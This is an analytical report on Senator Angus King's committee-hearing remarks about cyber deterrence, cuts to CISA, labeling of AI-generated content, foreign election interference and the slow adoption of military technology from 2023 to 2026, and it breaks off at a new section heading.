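# Angus King's hearing remarks on artificial intelligence, cyber threats and national security

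## King's role in the Senate and the record of the hearings

Angus King is an independent senator from Maine who caucuses with the Democrats. He sits on the two Senate committees that question the country's military and intelligence chiefs, and he co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which began work on US cyber strategy in 2019. For years he has argued in hearings that foreign governments hack American networks because they face no consequences.

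King's interest in artificial intelligence (AI) is documented separately from his remarks on cyber threats. On 16 April 2024 King and Senators Mitt Romney, Jack Reed and Jerry Moran published an outline for federal oversight of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The framework addresses "extreme risks", meaning biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats that advanced AI makes possible. Much of the hearing record concerns cyberattack or military technology in general. Whether King's cyber remarks and the framework form one continuous position depends on what he said at hearings about AI specifically.

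### Two committees and a commission

The Armed Services Committee oversees the Department of Defense and the military commands, writes the annual defense authorization bill and examines nominees for senior military posts. The Select Committee on Intelligence, which the Senate created in 1976, oversees the CIA and the other intelligence agencies. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2025) lists King and Moran as full members and Reed as an ex officio member, so three of the framework's four signatories sat on the committee in some capacity.

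Cyber policy falls under both the Armed Services and Intelligence committees. Cyber Command, the US military command for operations in cyberspace, has the same leader as the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects signals intelligence and helps protect government systems. Because of this arrangement, known as the "dual hat", a nominee for the job faces two confirmation hearings. Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd went before Armed Services on 15 January 2026 and Intelligence on 29 January. In remarks published by SWARK Today as *Chairman Cotton's Opening Remarks for Lt. Gen. Joshua Rudd's Confirmation Hearing* (2026), the Intelligence chairman, Tom Cotton, attributed the two hearings to "sequential referral", in which the second committee takes up the nomination after the first. King sits on both committees, so he could question Rudd about deterrence twice in two weeks.

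The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the civilian agency that helps companies and states defend their networks. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security, so other committees do most of its oversight. King still brings it up, and in May 2024 he praised its relationship with state election officials.

Cyber deterrence means discouraging attacks by making attackers expect consequences, in cyberspace or elsewhere. The Solarium Commission's 2020 report made this part of a broader strategy with three layers, called "layered cyber deterrence". The first layer shapes other countries' behavior through alliances and agreed norms. The second denies attackers the benefit of an attack by making networks harder to break into and quicker to recover. The third imposes consequences on those who attack anyway. King's questions at hearings focus heavily on the third layer.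 He does not dismiss the others, but he usually complains that better passwords and software patches are not enough. *King Secures Agreement from National Security Advisor Nominee on Cybersecurity Posture* (2026), from the Office of Senator Angus King, credits the commission with dozens of recommendations that became law, including the creation of a National Cyber Director.

King also co-leads the Armed Services Committee's subcommittee on strategic forces, which handles nuclear weapons and missile defense. He was not on the committee's cybersecurity subcommittee in 2025, which matters when reading the attendance lists.

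### Five minutes and a closed door

An open hearing starts with statements from the chair, the senior member of the other party and the witnesses. The chair then calls on senators one by one, and each gets about five minutes for both questions and answers. The limit is not strictly enforced, and at the Intelligence Committee's hearing of 11 March 2024, Senator Michael Bennet complained that almost all the other senators had run over by a minute and a half.

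King tends to cover several subjects in one turn of questioning. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Worldwide Threats* (2023), he covered the share of surveillance resources devoted to drug smuggling, Chinese munitions for Russia, the chance that Vladimir Putin would use nuclear weapons, and the renewal of Section 702, the law under which agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad. In the committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on Worldwide Threats* (2024), he covered cyber deterrence, Russian interference in elections, terrorism, and Putin's beliefs about NATO, and stopped because his time was up. Since he fits so many subjects into a turn, the absence of another is weak evidence about what he cares about. Senators can also send witnesses written questions after a hearing. The printed record of the March 2024 hearing has only one set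 of written answers, to questions from Senator James Lankford.

Much of the discussion of cyber operations happens in closed session, because a public answer could reveal how an agency gets into a foreign network or what it learned there. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Authorization Request for Appropriations for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) covers the cybersecurity subcommittee's hearing of 9 April 2025. At that hearing, Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of both Cyber Command and the NSA, spoke of the need to act while protecting intelligence sources and methods. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rounds, noted that members had already discussed the threats in detail in closed session. Senators also held a classified session before the subcommittee's AI hearing two weeks earlier and before the full committee's Cyber Command hearing in April 2026.

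In 2023 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, offered to answer King's questions about Chinese munitions and Russian nuclear use in closed session. King pressed for a public answer on nuclear use and was told it was "unlikely", which the Director of National Intelligence, Avril Haines, strengthened to "very unlikely". In May 2024 Berrier's successor, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, likewise told Senator Mazie Hirono that the agencies were applying AI and that "in closed session we can also talk about counter-AI". The public record therefore probably omits some of what senators have heard about AI, and perhaps some of what King has asked.

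### Transcripts, press releases and news reports

The committee transcript is the best source for King's exact words, but it contains errors. In May 2024, the stenographer listed Roger Wicker as a senator from Missouri instead of Mississippi and described an industry group for content provenance as one for "Content Prominence". The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Special Operations Command* (2026) has "wider shed moment" instead of "watershed moment". That error would mislead nobody, but a stenographer could also mishear a technical term.

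Committees also produce two official versions of some hearings. The April 2025 hearing has a stenographic transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on United States Cyber Command* (2025), and an edited volume from the Government Publishing Office. The edited volumes come out late, and the one for March 2024 did not appear until 2025. Editing can add mistakes as well as remove them. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), an editor spelled out PLA, China's People's Liberation Army, as "People's Liberation Party". Broadcasters' transcripts are less reliable than either official version. CNN's *Senate Hearing on Worldwide Threats with Trump Intel Officials* (2026) carries a warning that it is a rush transcript and may change.

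King's office often publishes an exchange as dialogue on the day of the hearing. The wording is probably close to what King said, but his office is an interested party and its releases contain errors. *Military Nominee Cannot Answer Senator King Question* (Office of Senator Angus King, 2026) quotes King as referring to "Assault Typhoon", almost certainly Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking group that broke into American telephone networks. The headline of the release on Rudd's second hearing calls him a nominee for national security advisor, a White House post, but the text below correctly identifies him as the nominee for director of the NSA.

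The releases' selectiveness is a bigger problem than their spelling. A release is good evidence that King raised the subjects it covers, but he may also have raised subjects it omits. Outside reporting can help check the gist of a release. Defense One's *Rudd defends qualifications to lead NSA, Cyber Command at confirmation hearing* (2026) agrees with the release on Rudd's first hearing, reporting that the nominee stopped short of endorsing more aggressive cyber responses. The Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript of that hearing (2026) should take precedence over the release for exact wording.

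News reports quote the least, but a specialist reporter can describe a pattern across hearings that a single transcript can't show. DefenseScoop (2025), covering a nomination hearing on 6 May 2025, reported that King had raised cyber deterrence at almost every Armed Services cyber hearing in recent years. General reporters focus on the main story of the day, which was a leaked group chat about military strikes when the intelligence chiefs testified on 25 March 2025. Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that King pressed the new Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, on whether the chat's contents were classified. Any question he asked about technology in the same turn could easily have gone unreported.

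### The hearings from 2023 to 2026

In the table below, "No" is based on a complete transcript of King's turn. "Not in the release" means King's office published an exchange with no reference to AI. "Open" means there is no finding either way. The entry for March 2026 draws on the Office of Senator Angus King's *Intelligence Officials Tell Senator King They Assessed Iran Would Likely Hold the* (2026).

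| Date | Committee | Witnesses | King's question | Did King mention AI? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2023 | Armed Services | Haines, Berrier | Drug smuggling, Chinese munitions, nuclear risk, Section 702 | No | Senate Armed Services Committee |
| 11 March 2024 | Intelligence | Haines, five other agency officials | Ukraine, TikTok, fentanyl, the gap between NSA and FBI coverage | No | Senate Intelligence Committee |
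| 2 May 2024 | Armed Services | Haines, Kruse | Cyber deterrence, elections, terrorism, Putin and NATO | No | Senate Armed Services Committee |
| 25 March 2025 | Intelligence | Gabbard, other agency heads | Whether a leaked chat was classified | Open | Bangor Daily News |
| 25 March 2025 | Armed Services, cybersecurity subcommittee | Experts from RAND, Scale AI and Cohere | None; King not on the attendance list | Does not apply | Senate Armed Services Committee |
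| 9 April 2025 | Armed Services, cybersecurity subcommittee | Hartman | The exchange belongs to the next section | Open | Senate Armed Services Committee |
| 6 May 2025 | Armed Services | Katherine Sutton, nominee for the Pentagon's cyber policy post | A stated doctrine of cyber deterrence | Open | DefenseScoop |
| 15 January 2026 | Armed Services | Rudd, Lt. Gen. Francis Donovan | The mission off Venezuela; a declared cyber deterrent | Not in the release | Office of Senator Angus King |
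| 29 January 2026 | Intelligence | Rudd | Cyber deterrence; candid advice to the president | Not in the release | Office of Senator Angus King |
| 18 March 2026 | Intelligence | Gabbard, CIA Director John Ratcliffe, other agency heads | Whether officials warned the president about the Strait of Hormuz | Not in the release | Office of Senator Angus King |
| 28 April 2026 | Armed Services | Rudd, Sutton, two special operations officials | None; King not on the attendance list | Does not apply | Senate Armed Services Committee |

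King doesn't mention AI in any of the three complete turns. He came closest in March 2024, when he questioned the FBI director, Christopher Wray, about TikTok. Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, had earlier called the app's algorithm one of the best AI algorithms in the world. King worried that Chinese control of the company gave China access to Americans' data and influence over what they see. Wray, not King, brought up the algorithm in their exchange, so this hardly counts as a remark on AI.

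The hearing of 2 May 2024 is more informative because it took place sixteen days after King and the three other senators published their framework. Other senators raised AI at the hearing. Hirono asked whether the agencies were using it to collect intelligence, and Senator Jacky Rosen asked about rivals who ignore American ethical standards. Senator Gary Peters raised deepfakes and a method for verifying where digital content comes from. That method is related to watermarking, which puts a detectable mark in AI-generated content to show its origin. King spent his turn on deterrence, elections, terrorism and Putin. One five-minute turn is only weak evidence against the idea that King raised the framework's concerns at every hearing where he had the chance.

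The published exchange from March 2026 follows the same pattern, and the obvious explanation is that the United States was at war with Iran. *Senate Intelligence Committee Holds 2026 Worldwide Threats Hearing* (Wang, 2026) puts the war first among the subjects that senators raised. AI was still a major subtheme of the threat assessment that the intelligence agencies released that day, according to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026).

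King's two absences deserve little weight. He missed the subcommittee's AI hearing in March 2025, which only Rounds and Rosen attended. He did not belong to the subcommittee, and the Intelligence Committee held its own hearing with the agency chiefs that day, so his absence is not evidence about his interest in AI. Two weeks later he attended a hearing of the same subcommittee as a non-member to hear Hartman. He was one of four senators at that session, which The Record, a cybersecurity news site, described as sparsely attended and less than 50 minutes long. His absence in April 2026 is a little more notable because the full committee, to which he belongs, held that hearing. Even so, the attendance list covers only the public part, which followed a classified session and a delay for a floor vote.

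The table omits several hearings at which King may have spoken about AI. The most important is the Intelligence Committee's September 2023 hearing, because it was about AI. The same committee's May 2024 election hearing is also a likely place for a question about AI and deception. The table also leaves out two public sessions of the cybersecurity subcommittee, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on Defense of the Department of Defense Information Network* (2025), from 21 May 2025, and a session on Cyber Command's workforce, which the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) held on 28 January. It includes nothing after June 2026.

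## Cyberattacks and the case for deterrence

King made his argument for deterrence most fully at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 9 April 2025, when he questioned Lieutenant General William Hartman. He said that the United States relies on deterrence everywhere in its military strategy except in cyberspace, where it suffers one attack after another and "nothing ever happens to the adversary".

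King argues that cyberattacks will continue until the United States starts to punish them, because they are cheap and the attackers expect no punishment. He asked Hartman to picture someone in the Kremlin proposing to interfere in an American election, and said that with no risk of a response, the natural answer would be "why not?"

An attacker compares the expected gain from an attack with the resources needed to mount it plus the expected harm from retaliation, which is the harm retaliation would do multiplied by the chance that it comes. King thinks foreign governments put this expected harm at roughly zero.

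### What a deterrent needs

Hartman agreed that the country had to keep improving its ability to deter and respond. King replied that he didn't doubt the ability, but that the country lacked a doctrine. Cyber Command had demonstrated the ability in 2018 under General Paul Nakasone, when it began sending teams to look for intruders on allies' networks ("hunt forward") and disrupting attackers abroad before they could reach American targets ("defend forward").

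King argued that a deterrent requires capacity, the will to use it, and an adversary who knows about both. He illustrated the last condition with *Dr. Strangelove*, Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film, in which the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine to deter a nuclear attack but has not yet announced it when American bombers set off. The machine cannot deter the attack because the Americans don't know it exists. King added that the penalty need not be a cyberattack, as long as the adversary expects some punishment.

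King's two main examples were the 2014 hack of Sony Pictures, which the US government blamed on North Korea, and Salt Typhoon. He said the United States had not responded to either, which is not literally true. President Obama ordered sanctions on North Korea over the Sony attack in January 2015, and the Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company in January 2025 for its alleged part in Salt Typhoon. A more defensible claim is that these penalties were too small to change anyone's behavior. That is plausible, since the attacks continued, but hard to test, because nobody can count the attacks that a threat prevented.

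Secret responses also complicate King's claim that nothing ever happens to attackers. Hartman told Senator Mike Rounds that a presidential memorandum from Donald Trump's first term had increased Cyber Command's ability to carry out operations tenfold. If some of those operations punished attackers, King could not have discussed them in an open hearing. But secret punishment can deter only the government that suffers it, and perhaps not even that government if it can't tell who caused the damage. King's case for a public doctrine is therefore stronger than his claim that attackers go unpunished.

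Hartman mainly replied that China and other adversaries will always carry on some activity, and that he wanted to concentrate on deterring operations that seriously affect national security. He also argued that being able to watch Salt Typhoon and Volt Typhoon gave the United States an advantage, because the government could work with companies to build defenses against what it saw. (Volt Typhoon is the Chinese operation that US officials accuse of hiding inside critical infrastructure.) Earlier in the hearing, he had said Cyber Command estimated that its agreements with infrastructure organizations in Guam had reduced the threat to them by about 25 percent, but he did not explain how it arrived at the figure.

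King accepted that defensive work was worthwhile, but told Hartman that "you can't patch your way out of this". Hartman offered to say more in closed session.

I think Hartman was right that a deterrent has to be selective. Salt Typhoon was mainly espionage, and the NSA itself collects foreign communications, so an American threat to punish all spying would not be believable. Volt Typhoon supports King's argument better, because access to a power or water system has little use except to disrupt it. Adversaries may take anything below a selective doctrine's threshold as permitted, but a threat that covers everything is worse. Hartman's opening statement had promised "an overwhelming response" to any attempt to undermine American security, and nothing of the kind had followed Salt Typhoon.

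King did not say where he would set the threshold or what the penalty should be, which is the largest gap in the argument he made that day.

King also did not mention AI in the exchange on deterrence or when he spoke again later in the hearing. But Rounds asked about DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese AI model released that year, and Hartman said that Cyber Command had built large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, into its hunt-forward kits and offensive tools.

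### Two answers from Rudd

King made much the same case to Lieutenant General Joshua Rudd, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript of 15 January 2026. He asked whether Cyber Command and the NSA should develop "an offensive cyber declaratory deterrent policy". Rudd doubted that it was his role to declare policy. King agreed, but said that it would be Rudd's role to advise the president, and asked whether he personally believed that the country should have a publicly declared policy. Rudd answered that he did not know that it was his role to have that opinion, and that he would develop options and others would decide whether to declare them.

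King asked Rudd, "Are you simply a lever-puller?" King reminded him that he had promised at the start of the hearing to give the committee his personal views, even where they differed from the administration's. In King's view, Rudd either was breaking that promise or had no view, and King found both possibilities troubling.

Rudd's caution is understandable in a nominee, but it wasn't because the administration disliked the subject. Officials had been talking up more aggressive cyber operations for a year, according to Nextgov, a news site that covers government technology. Rudd himself described the problem in strong terms. The Record's *NSA, Cyber Command nominee defends record during Senate hearing* quotes him as saying that some people could consider the country already at war in cyberspace.

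Other senators pressed Rudd on the same point. Dan Sullivan, a Republican, asked whether the United States should go on the offensive, for instance by telling Russians and Chinese how rich their leaders had become. Rudd said that the country needed to be able to do both offense and defense, and that "we have to bring the fight to the enemy". Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said that there had to be some form of deterrence. Sullivan's proposal is an example of the non-cyber penalty that King had raised with Hartman but not specified.

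King tried again two weeks later in the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2026), asking whether it was important to establish a deterrent strategy that adversaries would know about and take into account. "The short answer is yes, I do," Rudd said. King repeated the line about patching and moved on to candid advice and alliances.

King's office presented this as an agreement, and it was, but King had asked an easier question than he did on 15 January, when he asked about a policy that was offensive and publicly declared. On 29 January he asked only for a strategy that adversaries would be aware of, and a government can make them aware of it privately. Rudd never said he favored a public declaration. When Senator James Lankford then asked how he would prepare lawful and effective options for the president, Rudd listed speed, scale, innovation and integration as his priorities,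 but did not say which responses he thought would deter anyone.

The transcripts show that King did not mention AI in his questions at either hearing, which his press releases had left unclear. He had opportunities to raise it. In his statement on 29 January, Rudd warned that cheap technologies, including AI, were giving a broader range of actors advanced capabilities. Susan Collins, the other senator from Maine, asked about the security of AI systems immediately before King's turn.

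By the spring, the administration's public position had moved closer to King's. On 28 April, Katherine Sutton, by then the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said that a purely defensive posture was no longer sufficient (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). She told Sullivan that malicious actors "will feel the consequences of their action", and cited the president's cyber strategy. This was the kind of public warning King had wanted for years, but it did not specify which attacks would bring which consequences, and Sutton's department was still writing its own strategy.

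### Cuts to CISA and weapons testing

King emphasizes retaliation, but he also values defense, as his objections to staff cuts at CISA show. After Hartman answered him on deterrence in April 2025, King asked for a second turn to talk about the agency. He cited reports of cuts of up to 90 percent, though he said the latest number was perhaps 40 percent, and said that CISA seemed to have closed the office that shared threat information with state election officials. He called this "unilaterally disarming" and compared the loss to disabling a carrier fleet.

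King's complaint was mainly about trust. He said state officials had been very reluctant to deal with CISA at first, and that it had taken years to build a relationship with them and with private companies. If he is right, a later administration could restore CISA's budget quickly and still wait years for their cooperation. Hartman said he did not understand what the actual decisions on CISA were, and that his organizations were still sharing information with its leaders.

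King later gave a lower figure at a Politico event, not a hearing, where Smalley, in *Sen. King*, reported him as saying that CISA had lost 30 percent of its staff and most of its seasoned leaders. He was especially worried about the loss of its office for public-private partnerships, because he estimated that 85 percent of the targets are in the private sector. David Harvilicz, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, replied on a later panel that "throwing money at the problem" doesn't work in cybersecurity and that the administration had chosen excellent people to lead the effort. Even good leadership doesn't replace the staff who had the contacts King was describing.

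On 31 July 2025 King raised a similar objection with Amy Henninger, the nominee to lead the Pentagon office that oversees the testing of weapons systems, including their resistance to cyberattack. *How in the World?* (2025), from King's office, reports that he told her the testing office had lost 70 percent of its staff just as the work of securing the supply chain had multiplied, and asked how she could do the job with the remaining staff. Henninger said that nobody had briefed her on the details and that the department had 60 days to reconsider what resources the office needed. She added that the military services' test agencies do the cyber testing, while the office provides oversight and analysis for certain programs.

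That answer narrows King's point without disposing of it. The tests would go on, but fewer independent people would be checking the results.

### Whether retaliation can reach AI-assisted attackers

King did not mention AI when he made this argument, but AI changes the calculation behind it. AI makes attacks cheaper, so deterring them takes a stronger threat of retaliation. It also increases the number of people who can attack.

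Retaliation works best on an attacker whom the victim can identify and who has something to lose. A government usually fits that description, but a criminal group may be anonymous or beyond the reach of American police, and it can start again under a new name. King's remarks on 9 April were almost entirely about governments.

Defenders in late 2026 are worried about a mix of attackers. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Alexander Martin (2026) of The Record covered a 24 November warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin explained that attackers were taking software built for authorized security testing and running it on cheap open models, or on commercial models through illegal resellers. This doesn't require a government's budget, and it is hard to see what an American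 declaration of doctrine would mean to most of the people doing it.

Sutton described a related problem in April 2026, telling senators that AI had lowered the barrier to entry and was blurring the line between states and other attackers. If a small gang can run a campaign that looks like the work of an intelligence service, the United States will be slower to assign blame and more likely to blame the wrong attacker. A government can also more easily pass off its own attacks as the work of a gang.

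Criminals do respond to other kinds of consequences. In written answers after the April 2025 hearing, Hartman reported that ransomware incidents, in which attackers lock up data and demand payment, rose by about 9 percent in 2024 while the average payment fell by almost 33 percent worldwide. He thought law enforcement operations had very likely helped make the business less profitable. King's idea of consequences outside cyberspace could easily include arrests and seizures of money. But incidents still rose, and these figures predate the recent wave of AI-assisted attacks.

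The evidence for King's view is stronger for the most serious attacks. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said in 2026 that Britain was handling four nationally significant incidents a week and that most of them now traced back to hostile governments, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that used AI with considerable autonomy at nearly every stage. The company was still able to attribute the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, according to *The dawn of AI-orchestrated cyberattacks* (Adamski, Joyce and Ames, 2025).

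NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, though it will make them faster and more efficient. If so, retaliation can probably still deter governments that it could have deterred before AI. I think King's argument applies to a small share of AI-assisted attacks, but to a large share of the most serious ones.

### Patching against faster attackers

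King's line about patching is harder to reconcile with the British evidence. The NCSC said in November that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the tools didn't let attackers do anything a typical attacker couldn't already do. "UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks" (CyberScoop, November 2026) reported the agency's view that good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. An organization can therefore largely patch its way out of this kind of attack, if it also handles other basics such as protecting its passwords.

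But many organizations don't do the basics, and they have less and less time to start. Hartman noted in written answers that more than a quarter of exploited vulnerabilities were attacked within 24 hours of disclosure, and that was before the wave of autumn 2026. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), an NCSC official argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

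AI also helps with patching. Horne said in November that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). These fixes protect only the organizations that install them.

King's line is more persuasive about the Chinese operations he was discussing. Hartman told Senator Jacky Rosen that intruders who "live off the land" use legitimate credentials and imitate legitimate users, so standard antivirus programs struggle to find them. A patch may close the vulnerability an intruder used, but it does not remove one who is already inside with a valid password, and a well-funded government can wait for another vulnerability.

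The November finding describes attacks that had already happened, and it may soon be out of date. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), the agency was responding to two AI models having solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute, a practice network in which nobody had planted a flaw. The NCSC advised organizations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours. This advice is nearly the opposite of King's emphasis on deterrence. But it was written for companies and public bodies, which have no power to retaliate, so the fact that it doesn't mention deterrence is not evidence against deterrence.

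Patching within hours is least realistic for critical infrastructure, where an operator may have to shut down a plant to update its controls. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned of AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years. The FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had already been targeting infrastructure sectors worldwide since at least October, according to Newsweek's "FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks" (December 2026). If governments are behind those campaigns, the campaigns are the clearest case for the deterrent King wants. But ransomware gangs also attack hospitals and power companies, so the targets alone do not show whom the United States would have to threaten.

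## Adversaries' use of AI and the speed of change

King spoke about AI most directly on 7 September 2023, at a hearing on AI and American competitiveness held by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee, on which he also served. His main worry was deception. According to Rev's transcript, *Senate Committee Hearing on AI and U.S. Competitiveness*, he warned that AI disinformation could play "a pivotal role" in the election a year later.

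### Labels on AI-generated content

Senator Mazie Hirono had already said that false posts discouraged Maui residents from asking for federal disaster aid after the fire there that August, and that foreign governments had probably coordinated the posts and used AI to make them. Rick Stevens, an associate director of Argonne National Laboratory, recommended several defenses, including watermarks that only software would detect. He also wanted governments and other responsible sources to mark their own announcements as genuine.

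King wanted a label telling people when AI had produced a film or article. He did not want the government to decide what was true, but he thought people had "a right to know" the source. He asked whether Congress could require platforms to label AI material.

Stevens replied that the technology existed, and that the open questions were how to get companies to agree on a common method and how to enforce it. But he thought the approach was flawed because there would eventually be hundreds or thousands of AI generators, many of them open models from other countries, and someone in Russia or China could ignore an American law and produce any amount of unmarked material. He concluded that it would also be necessary to authenticate real content, so that a recording of a real meeting would carry a tag showing where it came from.

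This is a serious problem for King's proposal, because foreign governments worried him most. A labeling law would bind American companies but not those most likely to deceive viewers. It could even help the deceivers, since viewers used to labels may assume that anything without one is real. Stevens's prediction about open models has also come true, and the best of them are now Chinese. But his alternative would take a long time to work, because a missing tag won't show that a recording is fake until most genuine recordings carry one.

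A label also gives less information than King suggested, because it shows how someone made a video but not who made it. An honest campaign that used AI to illustrate an advertisement would have to label it, while a Russian agency could avoid the label by hiring a human writer. The proposal also depends on people believing a video less when it carries a label, and neither King nor Stevens cited any evidence that they do.

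By then, King had added a watermarking provision to the defense authorization bill for 2024. *With Increasing Misinformation Online, King Suggests that Americans Need Clear Labeling* (2023), from King's office, says in one passage that the provision requires companies and the government to develop watermarks, and in another that it evaluates technology that detects and watermarks generated content. The second description is closer to the final law, which told the Defense Department to hold a prize competition for such technology, a step that may produce better tools but doesn't require anyone to use them.

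### Warning voters in time

At an Intelligence Committee hearing on 15 May 2024 about foreign threats to that year's elections, King returned to the idea of disclosing sources. (The transcript's heading has the wrong date, but *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI* (Haines, 2024) has the right one.) Officials told the committee that Russia, China and Iran were the main countries looking to interfere, and that AI was making convincing fakes cheaper, as Klepper and Tucker (2024) reported in *Senators grill top U.S. intelligence officials about how they'll stop AI-armed adversaries*.

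Marco Rubio asked who would tell the public about a clearly fake video that nobody could yet trace. Avril Haines, the Director of National Intelligence, said she could do it, or that a state or local official might be better placed. An interagency group would decide, under a process called the notification framework. James Risch then asked whether she would also correct false statements by former American intelligence officials. Haines said this was not her responsibility.

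King said he did not want the government to be "the truth police" (Senate Intelligence Committee, 2024). He thought intelligence agencies should instead disclose when material came from a foreign source, whether or not it was true. He compared this to a Maine town meeting, where people judge a speaker partly by who the speaker is, and "you're not allowed to wear a bag over your head".

King reasons that a foreign government gains influence by hiding its identity. If officials reveal it, voters can discount the message, and the U.S. government never has to rule on political speech. But this works only if voters find out before they vote. King therefore called the notification framework "a bureaucratic nightmare" and said a warning in February was no use after a November election. Haines answered that the group could reach a decision within 48 hours, and King said this should be the standard.

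Finding out who made a fake can take longer than finding out that it is fake. In Rubio's example, officials following King's rule would have nothing to say until they had traced the video. They would also have nothing to say about a fake made by an American, although that may be the right result in a country that protects political speech.

Haines had described a recent success in which the CIA immediately said that a video promoted by Storm-1516, a Russian-affiliated group, was fake. The video showed a supposed whistleblower from a CIA-backed troll farm. The response was as fast as King could want, but the case was unusually easy because the CIA already knew whether it had such a troll farm. Haines also told the committee that the video's claim was "patently false", so she judged its truth as well as disclosing its source.

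King did not mention AI in these questions, although it was a main subject of the hearing. He used the rest of his turn to discuss election systems. He said the Russians had got into the systems of about 35 states in 2016 and, he believed, 2018, and he feared they had left "sleeper cells" that could delete voters from the rolls. Jen Easterly, then the director of CISA, replied that the equipment used to cast and count votes is not connected to the internet. That protects the count, but King was worried about voter registration systems, which Easterly said are connected.

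### The Slovak recording

Haines gave the committee an example that tests King's argument well, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US spymaster cites political turmoil in NATO ally Slovakia* (2024). Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, someone released a fake audio recording in which a candidate discussed rigging the vote with journalists. Analysts quickly showed that it was fake and found signs of AI manipulation. But Slovak law restricts campaigning and media commentary for 48 hours before the polls open, so news organizations and the government struggled to expose it. The candidate lost what Haines called "a very close election".

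The case supports King's point about timing. Experts knew the recording was fake, but this helped little while a blackout kept the media from freely reporting it. The United States has no such national blackout, so a correction there could spread faster.

It also shows that King's 48-hour standard is too slow, because a warning about the Slovak recording would have come on election day. King had asked for immediate disclosure before he accepted 48 hours, and the case suggests that he should have insisted on it. The case also raises a problem for his preference for identifying the source of content over judging whether it is true, because people quickly learned that the recording was fake, but Haines did not say who had made it.

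The recording probably did not decide the election. Robert Fico's party finished about five percentage points ahead of the candidate's party, which is a large gap for one recording to explain. Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, put more weight on years of Russian propaganda, which he blamed for a collapse in Slovak support for Ukraine. If Warner was right, even an instant warning about the recording would have addressed only a small part of the problem.

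### "New technologies" and old weapons

King's other theme is that the United States adopts technology too slowly. At an Armed Services hearing on 30 July 2024, he told Jane Harman, who chaired the Commission on the National Defense Strategy, that the first country to adapt new technologies generally wins wars. His examples were Genghis Khan's stirrups, the longbow at Agincourt, the tank in the First World War and radar in the Second. He said the United States was "woefully behind" on directed energy (weapons such as lasers), hypersonics, AI, cyber and information warfare, according to *New Technologies Win Wars* (2024), from King's office.

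King listed AI as one of five items, then moved directly to lasers. He complained that the directed energy budget had fallen by half in three years while American forces were using $4.3 million missiles to shoot down $20,000 Houthi missiles. It is also unclear whom he thought the country was behind. American companies made the leading AI models in 2024, as they do now, so the remark makes more sense as a complaint about the Pentagon's use of AI.

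He focused on the same weapons again in 2025. He called directed energy the "weapon of the future" in an exchange with Navy Secretary John Phelan that King's office (2025) published on 10 June. On 26 June he told Michael Dodd, a nominee for the Pentagon's critical technologies post, that a laser shot costs about 75 cents. According to *Adaptation of New Technology is What Wins Wars* (2025), from King's office, he named drones, hypersonics and directed energy, but not AI, as areas where the country had been slow.

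In October, King told General Kenneth Wilsbach, the nominee for Air Force chief of staff, that Ukraine was making 200,000 drones a month at an average of $500 each, and that the United States had nothing close to that capacity (King's office, 2025). Wilsbach agreed that the military should invest in drones.

If anything, King had understated Ukraine's output. In March 2026 Travis Metz, who runs the Pentagon's Drone Dominance program, told him that Ukraine had built about 4.5 million drones in 2025, or roughly 375,000 a month. Metz said the Pentagon would pay $5,000 each for its first batch and hoped to get the price below $2,000. He did not expect to match Chinese prices and noted that most Ukrainian drones had historically used mainly Chinese components. King advised him to set a price in advance and make the companies meet it, according to King's office (2026).

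The cost figures are a better argument than the history. Genghis Khan's main enemies had stirrups too, and Germany had radar in the Second World War. What these examples show is that it matters how well an army uses a technology, which is less exciting than being first but perhaps more relevant to a slow procurement system. The cost problem doesn't depend on the history at all. A country that spends 200 times as much on each interceptor as its enemy spends on each drone will have trouble in a long war. (The 75 cents is the price of a shot, of course, and leaves out the price of the laser.)

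### The speed of AI itself

King talked about the speed of AI at the 2023 energy hearing. He had asked ChatGPT for a poem about the committee's two leaders, Joe Manchin and John Barrasso, and he read it aloud, saying it had taken less than three seconds. He called this a "homely example" of "the radical nature of this technology". Manchin was pleased with his verses but later remarked that King could have found something harmful just as quickly.

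The poem shows how fast a model produces text, not how fast models improve, and King did not discuss the rate of improvement in that exchange. He immediately went on to ask whether AI could shorten the long queue of energy projects waiting to connect to the electricity grid, and urged the Energy Department to use it to do so "radically".

### Who decides a veteran's claim

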